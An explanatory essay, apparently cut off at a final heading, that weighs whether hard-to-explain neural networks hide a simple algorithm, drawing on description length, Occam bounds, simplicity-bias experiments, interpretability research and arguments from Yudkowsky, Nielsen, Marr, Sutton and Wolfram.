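# Do Learned Systems That Are Hard to Explain Contain a Simple Algorithm?

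## What would it mean for a learned system to hide a simple algorithm?

Neural networks are computer programs that learn their behaviour from data. Programmers write the code that trains a network, but not the steps by which the finished network recognises a face, picks a move in a board game or continues a sentence. For large networks, nobody can set those steps out in full. Some people infer that such a network contains a simple algorithm that nobody has found yet (the hidden-algorithm claim). Others hold that a system that has learned from a complicated world may have no accurate explanation much shorter than itself (the no-short-explanation view). Much of the disagreement arises because people mean different things by "simple" and "hidden", and have different parts of the system in mind.

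### How a network gets its weights

A neural network chains together many small arithmetic steps. Its basic part, a unit or neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. In many networks, that number is the total itself if it is positive and zero otherwise. The units form layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The weights, also called parameters, determine what the network does, so a language model can produce gibberish with one set of values and fluent prose with another. The largest language models have trillions of them, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, and nobody knows how to pick good values beforehand.

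So they start the weights at random values and train the network. The network receives an example, such as a snippet of text, and guesses the next word. A procedure called gradient descent then works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would have made the right answer more likely, and adjusts the weight in that direction. A language model goes through this trillions of times, and no person picks any of the final values. Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, told the magazine that the work is like growing tomatoes, because one can water and weed the plant without knowing how it works.

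Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, while the trained network consists of millions of weights.

Anyone with access to those weights can print them all and record how strongly every unit responds to a given input. Quanta Magazine compares this to having a perfect map of a brain and an electrode on every neuron. Yet this information does not let anyone predict how the model will respond to a new prompt. A single weight of 0.037 means nothing alone, because its effect depends on the numbers that reach it, and those depend on all the weights before it. Gyges's *Do we understand how neural networks work?* uses the example of a poem that a language model writes on request. Each word depends on every word of the request, the words of the poem so far, a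 small random factor and the exact values of the weights. A computer can trace all of this, but a summary tends to be either uninformative or still too much to take in.

Single neurons looked like an obstacle too, since many seemed to respond to unrelated things. A famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata offers the working hypothesis that most neurons are legible after all. His preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggest that roughly 90% have one main job, whereas a 2023 project that he started at OpenAI found about 1.7% interpretable. He warns that the exact figure depends on the choice of thresholds. Even if he is right, knowing what each neuron detects doesn't explain how the neurons combine to produce an answer, which is what we would need to know to find an algorithm.

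### Measuring simplicity in bits

Description length gives "simple" a definite meaning: it is the number of bits needed to write something down in a fixed language.

The parity of a string of binary digits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 if it contains an even number. The string 1011000010 has four ones, so its parity is 0, and changing any one digit would make it 1. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 strings of ten digits, so a table that lists the parity of each in a fixed order takes 1,024 bits. The one-sentence definition of parity can replace the whole table. In Python, the expression `sum(x)%2` computes parity in eight characters, or 64 bits at the usual eight bits per character. For strings of twenty digits, the table grows to more than a million entries, while the expression stays the same.

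A second table of 1,024 answers, filled by tossing a coin, has the same shape and size as the parity table, but almost certainly no sentence can replace it, because there are far fewer short descriptions than tables. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) explains that n binary digits give 2ⁿ possible inputs and 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible tables of answers. For ten binary digits that is 2¹⁰²⁴ tables, a 309-digit number, while only 2⁶⁴ descriptions are 64 bits long. The vast majority of random tables are therefore complex.

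Most interesting cases fall between the two. Suppose someone flips 20 of the answers in the parity table. The 64-bit expression plus a list of the 20 exceptions, with ten bits for each position, takes 264 bits, still far fewer than the table's 1,024. With 96 exceptions, this description takes 1,024 bits and is no shorter than the table, although a more efficient code for the exceptions would allow somewhat more of them before the saving disappeared. So an explanation can be partly right, and one can ask how much it leaves unexplained.

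The ideal version of the measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. No general procedure can compute it, so in practice people compare the descriptions they have. Researchers who try to explain networks use the same measure. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), a study of small networks that do arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, treats an explanation as a compact description and counts a list of the output for every possible input as zero understanding. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes that researchers improve explanations by reducing their description length. It also concedes that standard measures of complexity assume a reader with unlimited computing power, which is a poor model of a human being.

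Board games show that this weakness is serious. Lillicrap and Kording observe that tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 games, yet three rules are enough for unbeatable play. For Go, they write, there is no known compact way to express the value of a position. Strictly speaking, a one-page program could compute that value by following every possible continuation to the end of the game and working backwards, but no computer could ever finish running it. As far as anyone knows, Go has no short description that somebody could also use.

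### Four things that can be simple or complex

When people argue about whether a network is simple, they may be talking about any of these:

- the training procedure, meaning the code that lays out the network and adjusts its weights;
- the rule behind the task, meaning whatever makes an answer the right one;
- the input-output behaviour, meaning the answers that the finished network gives, mistakes included;
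- the mechanism in the weights, meaning the steps that lead from input to answer.

Parity shows that a network's behaviour can be much more complex than the rule for its task. The rule fits in one sentence, and a network that gets all 1,024 strings right has equally simple behaviour. If a network gets 20 of them wrong, its behaviour takes four times as many bits to write down, even though the rule is the same.

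Networks that give identical answers can work in quite different ways. One hand-built network could have ten on-off units, where the first switches on if the string has at least one 1, the next if it has at least two, and so on up to ten. The output adds the odd-numbered units and subtracts the even-numbered ones. For a string with four ones this gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0, and for a string with five it gives 1. This network counts, and it needs 120 numbers. Another hand-built network could have 512 units, each of which switches on for exactly one of the 512 strings with an odd number of ones, and an output that adds them up. It needs 6,144 numbers, never counts anything, and gives the same answer to every string as the first network. Nobody could tell the two apart from their answers. A person who read their weights could, but only because both networks follow a neat plan, and gradient descent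 doesn't supply a plan with the weights it produces.

Training can also fail to find a rule that is short. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, proved that for any fixed parity above some minimal size, training a network with one hidden layer by a form of gradient descent fails to produce anything meaningful. The rule and the training code are both simple, but the trained network does not compute parity.

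Arguments about opaque networks often confuse one item on the list with another. People take short training code as a sign that the trained network must be simple, or correct answers as a sign that it follows the textbook method. The same confusion can lead them to conclude that there is nothing left to explain. In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) reject the idea that nobody knows how these systems work. They argue that because people designed and built the systems, people know their structure, what they are for and which function they are trained to approximate. In their view, calling such a machine a black box mystifies it and helps to sell AI.

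They are right about what people know, and that experts can grasp a system without predicting everything it does. But their list covers the design, the purpose and the target, and leaves out the steps that training has put into the weights. Someone who knows the rules of chess and the wiring of a computer does not yet know whether a chess program looks three moves ahead or ten, and the dispute is about facts of that kind. Gyges makes the same distinction, saying that people understand the architecture, the training method and the objective, but do not deeply understand the system that training produces. This is why engineers are reverse-engineering something they made.

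### How much the claim asserts

"There must be an algorithm in there" can mean several things, and they run from nearly trivial to very ambitious:

1. There is some reason why the system works.
2. The reason has a short statement.
3. A person could understand that statement.
4. A person could find it.

The claim that some reason exists for a network's output is almost trivial. The output follows from the weights and the input by arithmetic, so a full printout of the calculation is a reason. A network that had memorised the coin-toss table would also have a reason for its outputs, which is that it stores the answers, but there would be no short description of what it stores. Lillicrap and Kording stress that researchers already have a complete description of their networks in this sense, and say they know nobody who feels they grasp how the processing works.

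A shorter description may still be too hard for a person to follow. The same paper reports that researchers could not readily compress networks for ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, below about 100,000 free parameters, and that humans could not meaningfully understand even the compressed versions. It leaves open the possibility that a future AI system might understand a network that no human can.

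Even a description that anyone could follow may be hard to find. Suppose a table contains the 1,024 binary digits of pi that begin at the billionth place. A schoolchild could understand that one-sentence description, but the digits look like coin tosses, and a person who saw only the table would have very little hope of guessing where they came from.

The claim that a learned system hides a simple algorithm requires at least that a short statement of the algorithm exists. People who make the claim usually also expect that someone will one day find and understand that statement. The fact that a network works shows only that it works for some reason, which may be too complex to state briefly.

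### Hidden by whom?

A system is opaque when people cannot follow how it works. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity, only the first of which involves deliberate hiding. The first is secrecy, as when a company keeps its code secret to protect its business. The second is lack of training, since most people never learned to read code. The third is a mismatch between calculation in a very large number of dimensions and the way people reason.

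Only secrecy is concealment in the ordinary sense. A company can end it by publishing the weights, as several developers do, and courses in programming and mathematics can remedy the lack of training. But an expert who has the published weights still faces the mismatch. Nobody created the mismatch on purpose, and it does not imply that the system contains a simple algorithm, just as the difficulty of remembering the coin-toss table does not imply that the table hides a rule.

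Mechanistic interpretability tries to overcome this mismatch by explaining a network's behaviour through the computations its weights perform. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) hold that people understand a network's decision-making when knowledge of its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or reach other practical goals such as controlling it. Researchers break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact, and test them, for instance by copying the internal activity from one prompt into the model's processing of another to see whether the answer changes. A part that carries out an identifiable piece of the computation is called a circuit. For years the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic aimed to understand networks fully in this way. In *Interpretability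 team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that over the past year the team has turned towards work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

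## Why infer a simple algorithm from a system nobody can explain?

Interpretability teams have lowered their ambitions, but the belief that networks contain simple algorithms never depended much on what those teams found. Some of the arguments for it are older than today's language models. The arguments come from biology, the history of science and the mathematics of learning, and some are much stronger than others.

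### A world that cannot add

In 2007 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published *Artificial Addition*, a parable about people who can add by instinct but don't know how they do it. Their pocket calculators rely on a table of sums that experts type in by hand for numbers from zero to one hundred, so entering 200 + 200 produces an error message. The best experts think it will take at least a century to build a calculator that adds as well as a twelve-year-old. People propose entering more facts, letting machines collect facts from the web, copying evolution or waiting for faster computers, but nobody looks for the rule that produces the sums. One person wants to train neural networks so that machines will do arithmetic without their makers ever understanding how. Another thinks people will probably never know the fundamental nature of arithmetic.

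The joke works because readers know the rule for addition. A table of sums for zero to one hundred has 101 × 101 = 10,201 entries. The method children learn at school needs only the hundred sums of two single digits and an instruction for carrying, and it works for numbers of any length. So a skill can look like an endless list of facts, even to people who have it, and still follow a short rule. Yudkowsky was criticising people who call a problem "emergent" or "unknowable" when they simply lack an insight they could acquire.

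But suppose the same people wanted a machine that gives the telephone number of anyone in town. It would also need a giant table and fail on any name nobody had entered. Someone would surely suggest that a basic insight was missing, and would be wrong, because no rule leads from names to numbers. The people in the story can't tell the two cases apart. The parable is a good answer to anyone who concludes that there is only a list because a list is all they can see, but it gives no reason to expect a rule where nobody has found one.

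Yudkowsky included neural networks in his parable as one more way of avoiding the problem, but that plan has since worked for arithmetic and much else. People could build the machines without first having the insight. The parable doesn't address the separate question of whether the machines contain a rule.

### Fire, life and lottery numbers

Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Nate Soares in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that people can in principle understand intelligence, partly because people have often declared things to be beyond understanding and have usually been wrong. As late as 1903, the physicist Lord Kelvin wrote that biologists were coming to accept a "vital principle" beyond physical and chemical forces. Biochemists later explained living things without one.

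The history of solved mysteries is a fair warning against treating the unknown as unknowable, but it is weak evidence for a simple algorithm. It leaves out the mysteries that remain unsolved, and even the solved ones can have complicated explanations. The vitalists were wrong to think that nobody could understand life, but the chemistry that replaced their vital force takes many textbooks to describe, even for a single cell.

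Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that repetition points to a common cause. Long before anyone knew what fire was, people could have noticed that it burned in much the same way in many places. Last week's winning lottery numbers came up only once, so there is nothing to learn from them. Intelligence also recurs. A bee's brain suits life in a hive and cannot build dams, but humans designed nuclear reactors with brains that had evolved in people who chipped stone axes, without first growing a special region for the purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that some underlying pattern must have served for all these tasks.

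A recurring behaviour needs a cause, but that cause can take a long time to describe. Hundreds of millions of English speakers say "went" and not "goed" because they have memorised much the same list of irregular verbs. The nuclear reactor is better evidence of a simple algorithm than repetition is, because no list covers a task that nobody has met before. The mathematical argument for the hidden-algorithm claim also rests on success on new cases, and it deserves closer examination than an analogy with fire allows.

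Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a language model like ChatGPT may have no description that is both complete and short, because the machinery behind a single behaviour could be in a thousand different places. They argue that there could still be a compact theory of intelligence, just as chemists know what fire is even though nobody may ever be able to predict which splinter of a burning log will become the first ember to drift west.

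Yudkowsky and Soares also mention Deep Blue, the chess computer whose programmers wrote its code by hand and understood all the principles behind it. A machine can therefore play superhuman chess without being opaque, but it doesn't follow that a network that learned chess from examples contains a program like Deep Blue's. In a shorter companion piece, *Is intelligence understandable in principle?*, they write that when AIs work, "they work for reasons", and that people could come to understand those reasons. They leave open whether the reasons ChatGPT works can be stated briefly.

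### How much the genome can specify

Michael Nielsen asks a related question about the brain in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. His main argument is based on an estimate of how much information it takes to build a human brain.

Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 125 million of some 3 billion positions. Each position holds one of four chemical letters, which takes two bits to record, so the difference is 250 million bits. Nielsen supposes that half of it concerns the brain, which leaves 125 million bits, about as much information as 25 million words of English, or thirty King James Bibles. A group of specialists could perhaps master that much between them. A rough description of the brain's 100 trillion connections, with ten numbers for each, would take about 70 quadrillion bits, more than half a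 billion times as many.

All these figures are rough, and Nielsen leaves out the DNA that people share with chimpanzees. But even the whole human genome holds only about 6 billion bits, and describing the brain's wiring takes more than ten million times as many. His conclusion still holds that genes cannot specify each of the brain's connections and must instead specify a general architecture and some principles by which the brain develops and learns.

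The estimate limits the size of the learning procedure, but not the size of what a person learns. Nobody is born knowing French vocabulary or the map of London, and adults who know them learned them from experience. In AI, the genome corresponds to the code that sets up and trains a network, which everyone agrees is short. An adult's knowledge corresponds to the trained weights, and the genome doesn't limit how complicated those can be.

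Nielsen describes an experiment that fits this division. In 2000, a team led by Mriganka Sur reported that it had rerouted the signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. That part developed an orderly map of visually responsive cells, messier than the usual one but clearly similar, and the ferrets learned to respond differently to lights from different directions. The result suggests that different parts of the brain share some principles of learning, and that one learning procedure can build quite different machinery from different data.

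Against a simple algorithm, Nielsen quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who thought that intelligence comes from a great many different processes: "The trick is that there is no trick." David Marr and Richard Sutton have also doubted that a simple theory can explain everything in a mind. Nielsen finds Minsky's evidence unconvincing, since different brain regions could still arise from common principles. He prefers to work as though a simple algorithm existed, because optimists try more things. Yet he does not believe anyone will ever find a program for artificial intelligence that is a thousand lines or shorter.

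### Does good prediction require a short description?

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher then at the AI safety organisation Apollo, makes the most direct argument for simplicity inside trained networks. He made it in a public debate in September 2023 with Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who had just published a long critique of interpretability research. The transcript is titled *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*.

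Many large neural networks generalise, meaning that they do well on cases they never saw in training. Bushnaq finds this puzzling because these networks have more weights than training examples, which is enough room to memorise every example. He says solid mathematics shows that a function that keeps fitting new data must be simple, so the network must be running an algorithm with a shorter description than its weights. He contrasts GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, with a polynomial that has as many adjustable numbers. If the polynomial were fitted to the same internet text, it would do terribly on any new sentence, because it would be little more than a lookup table.

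The best-known theorem that connects short descriptions with good predictions is the Occam bound. Herrmann, in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, credits it to a 1987 paper by Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth. Suppose someone chooses a language for writing down rules before seeing any data, and then finds a rule of K bits that gives the right answer on N randomly drawn examples. With probability at least 1 − d, the rule's error rate on new cases from the same source is

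error ≤ (K ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / N

If a rule of 100,000 bits fits a million examples and d = 0.01, the numerator is 69,315 + 4.6. Dividing by a million gives an error rate of at most about 7%, with 99% confidence.

The proof works by counting. A rule that is wrong on 7% of all cases has a 93% chance of getting one random example right, and about a 1 in 10³¹⁵¹⁷ chance of getting a million right in a row. There are about 10³⁰¹⁰³ rules of 100,000 bits, far too few to make it likely that even one rule this bad fits all million examples. A rule of that length that does fit them all is therefore almost certainly wrong on less than 7% of cases.

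The theorem shows that short rules that fit the data will generalise. Bushnaq needs the converse, that rules that generalise are short. For a rule of two million bits, the formula gives an error rate of at most 139%. No error rate can exceed 100%, so we can't use this bound to predict whether the rule will generalise.

Some very long rules do predict well. Nearest-neighbour prediction stores all its training examples and gives each new case the answer of the most similar one. For example, a program could store a million random points on the globe, each marked as land or water. A new location would typically be about 11 kilometres from the nearest stored point, so the program would be right nearly everywhere except close to a shore. At 50 bits per point, the stored points would take up 50 million bits, which makes the Occam bound useless. More points would make the program more accurate but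 also longer. Deleting most of the points far from any shore would change few answers, but the remaining points would trace the world's coastlines, for which nobody has a short formula.

More sophisticated methods behave similarly. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, the 2025 journal version of the paper by Mingard, Rees and colleagues, discusses kernel methods and Gaussian processes, which predict from a new case's similarity to the training examples. These methods can memorise random data, yet they achieve low error rates on standard image collections.

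In the debate, Segerie said that strong chess players memorise what to do in certain endgames and that a chess network might do the same, in which case there might be no short description to find. Bushnaq agreed that networks must store some facts but thought that this part would be easy to understand. Researchers could treat the stored facts as a database and explain what makes the rest of the network look something up. In the map program, everything except the database can be described in one sentence about finding the nearest point. Someone who read that sentence would understand how the program works but not know where the land is. If a language model were built like that, it would contain a simple algorithm, but the algorithm would explain very little of what the model can do.

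The theorem doesn't strictly depend on short rules either. In a note called *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi points out that the argument works just as well for enormously long programs, provided there are only a few to choose from. Herrmann argues that the theorem gives no reason to prefer simplicity at all. In *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (2025), Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that he has left out elements of the method that rule out equally good algorithms favouring the most complex hypotheses. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg takes a middle position in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (2024). He argues that a simpler set of candidate rules comes with better guarantees, but that these are relative to the set, and only prior knowledge can show whether it contains a good rule. All of these accounts concern how many candidate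 rules there were before the data arrived, and it is hard to infer from this that a particular network contains a short algorithm.

### How short is short enough?

Even if the reverse of the theorem were true, a person might not call the explanation simple. At Nielsen's rate of one bit per letter of English, the 100,000-bit rule in the example holds as much information as 20,000 words. The bound is 7% whether those bits encode a well-organised manual that someone could read in an afternoon or 6,250 weights of 16 bits each, with no structure that anyone can recognise.

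Bushnaq gives another reason to think that networks are simpler than they look. A tiny network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another does exactly the same thing with weights 2 and 6 as with 3 and 4. Only the product matters, so the network has two weights but effectively one parameter. Larger networks have a lot of this redundancy. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that deals with it, replaces the number of weights with an effective number of parameters. According to Bushnaq, this effective number is massively lower than the raw count in the solutions that training finds, which helps explain why the networks don't simply memorise.

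That makes a network simpler than its weights, though it may still be complex. A commenter on the transcript says that cutting a trillion parameters to 100 million would still leave far too much for people to comprehend. Segerie called Bushnaq's argument one of the best he had ever heard for interpretability, but objected that a short description isn't necessarily one that humans can understand. Bushnaq himself calls it a "leap of faith" to go from a short description of some kind to one that looks like an algorithm people could run.

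### Networks that prefer simple functions

Experiments provide a better reply to the nearest-neighbour example than the Occam bound does. Even if long rules can generalise in principle, networks may in practice generalise because they favour simple functions, a tendency known as simplicity bias. Mingard and colleagues measured this bias in networks small enough to study in detail.

Their network takes seven binary digits and outputs 0 or 1, so there are 128 possible inputs and about 3 × 10³⁸ possible tables of answers. Before any training, the researchers set the weights at random a hundred million times and recorded which table the network produced each time. They estimated each table's complexity with a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which shortens files by exploiting repeated patterns. Each extra bit of complexity roughly halved a table's probability. Because the number of possible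 tables roughly doubles with each extra bit, the network was about as likely overall to produce a simple table as a complex one.

The researchers then trained the network on 64 of the inputs and tested it on the other 64. A learner that chose at random among the 2⁶⁴ tables consistent with the training data did no better than chance. The network did far better, as long as the rule was simple. To check that simplicity bias was responsible, the researchers weakened it by starting the weights from a much wider spread of values. The altered network still learned every training example but made many more mistakes on the rest. Both versions did badly on very complex rules. Networks trained on images of handwritten digits and everyday objects showed a similar pattern.

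This is much stronger support for Bushnaq than the theorem, because it shows that a preference for simplicity helps networks to generalise. When a network succeeds on new cases, it is reasonable to suspect that it has found a fairly simple function. But in the 2023 preprint, Mingard and colleagues show that as the training data grow, the functions the network finds cluster around the complexity of the rule behind the data. A network trained on parity-like puzzles might therefore end up with something short, if it learns them at all. A network trained on human language has to deal with idioms, street names and the plots of novels, which a preference for simplicity won't make any shorter. The researchers add that much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases other than simplicity.

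A bias towards simple functions is not always a bias towards rules that a person would find easy to state. *Why AI works* (Fink, 2026) analysed layers of randomly chosen logical operations and found an exponential bias towards simple functions, where a function is simple if it gives nearly the same answer to every input. With two inputs and a single random operation, the function that always answers "true" and two-digit parity each have a 1 in 16 chance of appearing. Three further layers raise the chance of "always true" to about 31% and lower that of parity to about 2%, even though parity can be defined in one sentence.

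Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff induction* that every method of prediction favours whatever is short in some language, and so has some sort of simplicity bias. He finds it interesting that networks favour tables that a popular compression method can shorten, but says that this "can only be a starting point". Researchers still have to work out which kinds of data suit that preference.

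No one has shown that the largest models are simple by these measures either. According to *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (2026), existing estimators of Kolmogorov complexity do not scale to modern networks. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) proposes a more practical measure, the effective degree of a polynomial that approximates the network. Across several designs and datasets, this degree tracks how well networks generalise. However, a low degree does not guarantee a short formula, since a polynomial of degree two in a thousand variables can have 501,501 terms.

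Simplicity bias can lead a network away from the rule people want it to learn. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes it as helping on familiar kinds of data but causing failures on unfamiliar ones, because it leads networks to rely on shortcuts. For example, a network might learn to recognise cows by the grass around them. A researcher might well find that simple rule in the weights, but it would not be an algorithm for recognising cows.

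### Optimism as an explicit assumption

Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi present the hidden-algorithm claim as a conjecture and state that they offer no arguments for its truth. Their version, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), is called the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form is that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligent system, provided that the system's knowledge falls within a certain class of complexity. The weak form makes the same claim about most of the important behaviour.

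They do argue that mechanistic interpretability depends on the principle. A network might use what they call alien concepts, which affect its answers but which nobody could translate into terms humans understand. If most of the important concepts in a network were alien, researchers could take it apart and still not understand it. This gives them good reason to hope the principle is true and to test it, but it is not evidence about what networks contain.

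Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave it to others to define the class of complexity and to say what counts as "most" of a model's behaviour. By contrast, the no-coincidence conjecture, which expresses a related hope, is precise enough for mathematicians to try to prove. Inspired by the fact that any universal machine can imitate any other, Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that minds may be universal explainers in a similar sense. But imitation is much easier than explanation. A computer can reproduce every step of a language model's arithmetic, and people still don't know why the model produced a given word.

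Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish explanation from compression. They note that a zip file is shorter than the original but does not obviously help anyone understand the contents. They also accept that some networks memorise answers or rely on a bag of heuristics, meaning many narrow rules without one general procedure. Their optimism assumes that people have as much time, and as many memory aids and other tools, as they need. A network whose explanation ran to a million pages, each clear to a patient reader, would therefore satisfy even the strong principle without containing a simple algorithm.

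## Why might a learned system have no short explanation?

Decades before anyone could train a large network, some people thought a system could be too complicated to have an explanation much shorter than itself. Some attributed this to tangled processes, and others to the number of facts in the world. These two reasons support different conclusions.

### The brain as its own shortest description

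In 1948 the mathematician John von Neumann compared brains with computing machines in a lecture called *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. He discussed Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's proof that a network of idealised neurons can do anything that a person can describe completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. Each of these neurons fires if enough of its excitatory inputs are active and none of its inhibitory ones are. Von Neumann argued that anyone who could say exactly what the human nervous system does would have shown that a network can do it, in answer to the frequent claim that no mechanism could.

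That left the question of whether people can give such descriptions. It is easy to describe how an organism might put any two straight-sided triangles into one category. But people also recognise triangles with curved sides, triangles with gaps in their sides, and triangles that are only suggested by shading, and each addition makes the description longer. Recognising triangles is only a tiny part of the general ability to see that one shape resembles another. Von Neumann saw no way to tell whether defining that ability would take thousands of volumes, millions, or some altogether impractical number. He suggested that the wiring of the visual brain might be the simplest definition. In simple cases a principle can be shorter to state than the network that carries it out, but in very complicated cases the network may be the shorter description.

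He offered this only as a possibility, supported by a passing reference to results in modern logic. But people who look for hidden algorithms tend to assume the opposite, that an ability has a definition shorter than the machinery behind it. If visual analogy has no short definition, then a network that sees resemblances as well as people do cannot contain one.

In a 1977 paper in *Artificial Intelligence*, David Marr, who studied vision at MIT, gave a reason why short descriptions might fail. He separated the theory of a computation (what a system computes and why) from the algorithm (how the system computes it). The Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves of different frequencies, has one theory but several algorithms. A computer can compute it step by step, and an optical device can do it all at once. Marr said that a problem has a Type 1 theory when its solution can be separated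 into a theory and an algorithm in this way.

Other problems may have only a Type 2 theory. In these problems, many processes act at the same time, and their interaction "is its own simplest description". Marr suggested protein folding as an example. As the chain of amino acids moves, only a few of the possible interactions matter at any moment, but those few are decisive. A simplified theory must leave out some interactions, so it will fail if most of them are crucial at some stage. The most promising research at the time simulated the whole process in detail. AlphaFold, a neural network, now predicts the shapes of many proteins accurately, but it has not provided a short theory of folding either.

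Marr thought of the two types as the ends of a spectrum. He suspected that separating a figure from its background draws on many different facts about images, which researchers would have to work out one by one. English grammar might be similar, in which case a neat theory of syntax would only approximate what a messier set of processes does. He also warned that nobody can be sure a problem lacks a Type 1 theory, because the key idea may be buried under the many small decisions that go into any large program. The same warning applies to someone who studies a trained network and finds no simple algorithm in it.

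### Balloons and other facts

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, attributes the complexity to the outside world. He draws on 70 years of AI research. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers tried to build human knowledge into their programs, and each time they lost to general methods that used more computing power, chiefly search and learning. Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He thinks researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or symmetries, and instead build in only methods that can discover such things.

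Sutton's history is good evidence about how to build AI, but weaker evidence about what trained systems contain. Programmers' failure to write down a good rule for recognising speech shows that such a rule is hard to find, but it could still be short. One of his examples even favours simplicity, because the machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which takes much less explaining than the chess knowledge that rival researchers had tried to build in. Sutton also lists symmetries among the things that are too complex, but he says that modern vision networks have certain invariances built in, and a mathematician can state many of those in a line.

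Lillicrap and Kording give a better explanation of why learned knowledge should be hard to shorten. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. These facts don't follow from any principle, and it seems unlikely that anyone is born knowing them. People can recognise roughly 30,000 categories of objects, and Lillicrap and Kording estimate that what a person knows about each takes more than a few bytes, and possibly megabytes. That is a very loose estimate, but even four bytes per category would total 960,000 bits, as much information as a book of about 190,000 words.

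Go has a similar problem. Any short list of rules would leave out others that would improve play a great deal. Some neuroscientists hope to describe the brain the way physics describes a gas, using quantities like temperature and pressure instead of following every atom. Lillicrap and Kording reply that this works for gases because the atoms are interchangeable and the effects of their past soon disappear. Each cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces that go back to birth. A compact model might still help predict eye movements, but they argue that it could not do what the brain does in any domain that has no compact description.

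They advise researchers to study the architecture, the objective and the learning rule instead. These fit on a few pages, and people who know them can build new systems and alter old ones. But these three things describe a particular trained network only in combination with its training data, which can be far larger than the network. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, mention a language model with 8 billion parameters that takes up about 32 gigabytes and was trained on about 7 terabytes of text, over 200 times as much.

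A Go network that learns only by playing against itself is different because it needs no outside data. The training code and random seed determine every weight, so the network has very low Kolmogorov complexity even if it has millions of weights. Someone with that short description could rebuild the network and still not know why it prefers one move to another. The claim that such a network has no short explanation is therefore plausible only if "explanation" means something people can use.

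Lillicrap and Kording do not rule out that someone will find a short explanation. They imagine an intermediate language in which programmers could write a strong image recogniser or Go player without training it. They also suggest looking for a proof that no meaningful understanding is possible, which would turn the dispute into a mathematical problem.

### Solutions that happen to work

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Stephen Wolfram describes training systems far simpler than neural networks, so that he could draw everything that happens inside them. One is a grid of black and white cells. Each cell takes its colour from three cells in the row above, using one of two small rules, and training decides which rule each position uses. The first row has a single black cell, and the aim is a pattern that survives for exactly 50 steps. A program repeatedly switches the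 rule at one random position and keeps the change unless it makes the result worse.

This crude method works, and each run finds a different solution. A few are simple, but most seem to work in complicated ways, and Wolfram can see no mechanism in them. A person can easily construct a simple solution by putting a single copy of the second rule in the right place, but random changes normally don't find it. So even when a task has a short solution, a system trained on the task may not contain that solution.

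Wolfram also compared grids that compute small logical functions. The grid an engineer would derive from a formula is easy to follow but much larger than the grids found by training. The smallest possible grids also look random. Searching for the shortest description can therefore lead to one that a person couldn't understand.

In another experiment, a single rule with 27 entries, each with three possible values, produces a pattern that lasts exactly 40 steps. The rule takes only 43 bits to write down, but following every step may be the quickest way to see why the pattern dies when it does. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no shortcut can replace running it. He expects trained systems to use such processes, so that people will find limited "pockets" of regularity but no general explanation of how the system works. He also thinks a system required to be understandable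 would lose much of its power. Dean Ball, in *On AI "Black Boxes"*, takes up this view and warns that regulations demanding perfect explainability are unlikely to age well.

These experiments show that training can produce a messy solution even when a neat one exists. It is unclear whether the same happens in large networks, because Wolfram's systems are tiny and he trained most of them by random changes, not by gradient descent. He judged largely from pictures that they had no mechanism, and he expects their computations to be irreducible but does not prove it. The 50-step task also has only one case to get right, so a general method would have no advantage over a solution that happens to work for that case. A general method would be much more useful to a network that has to add numbers it has never seen before.

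### Would another kind of model be easier to read?

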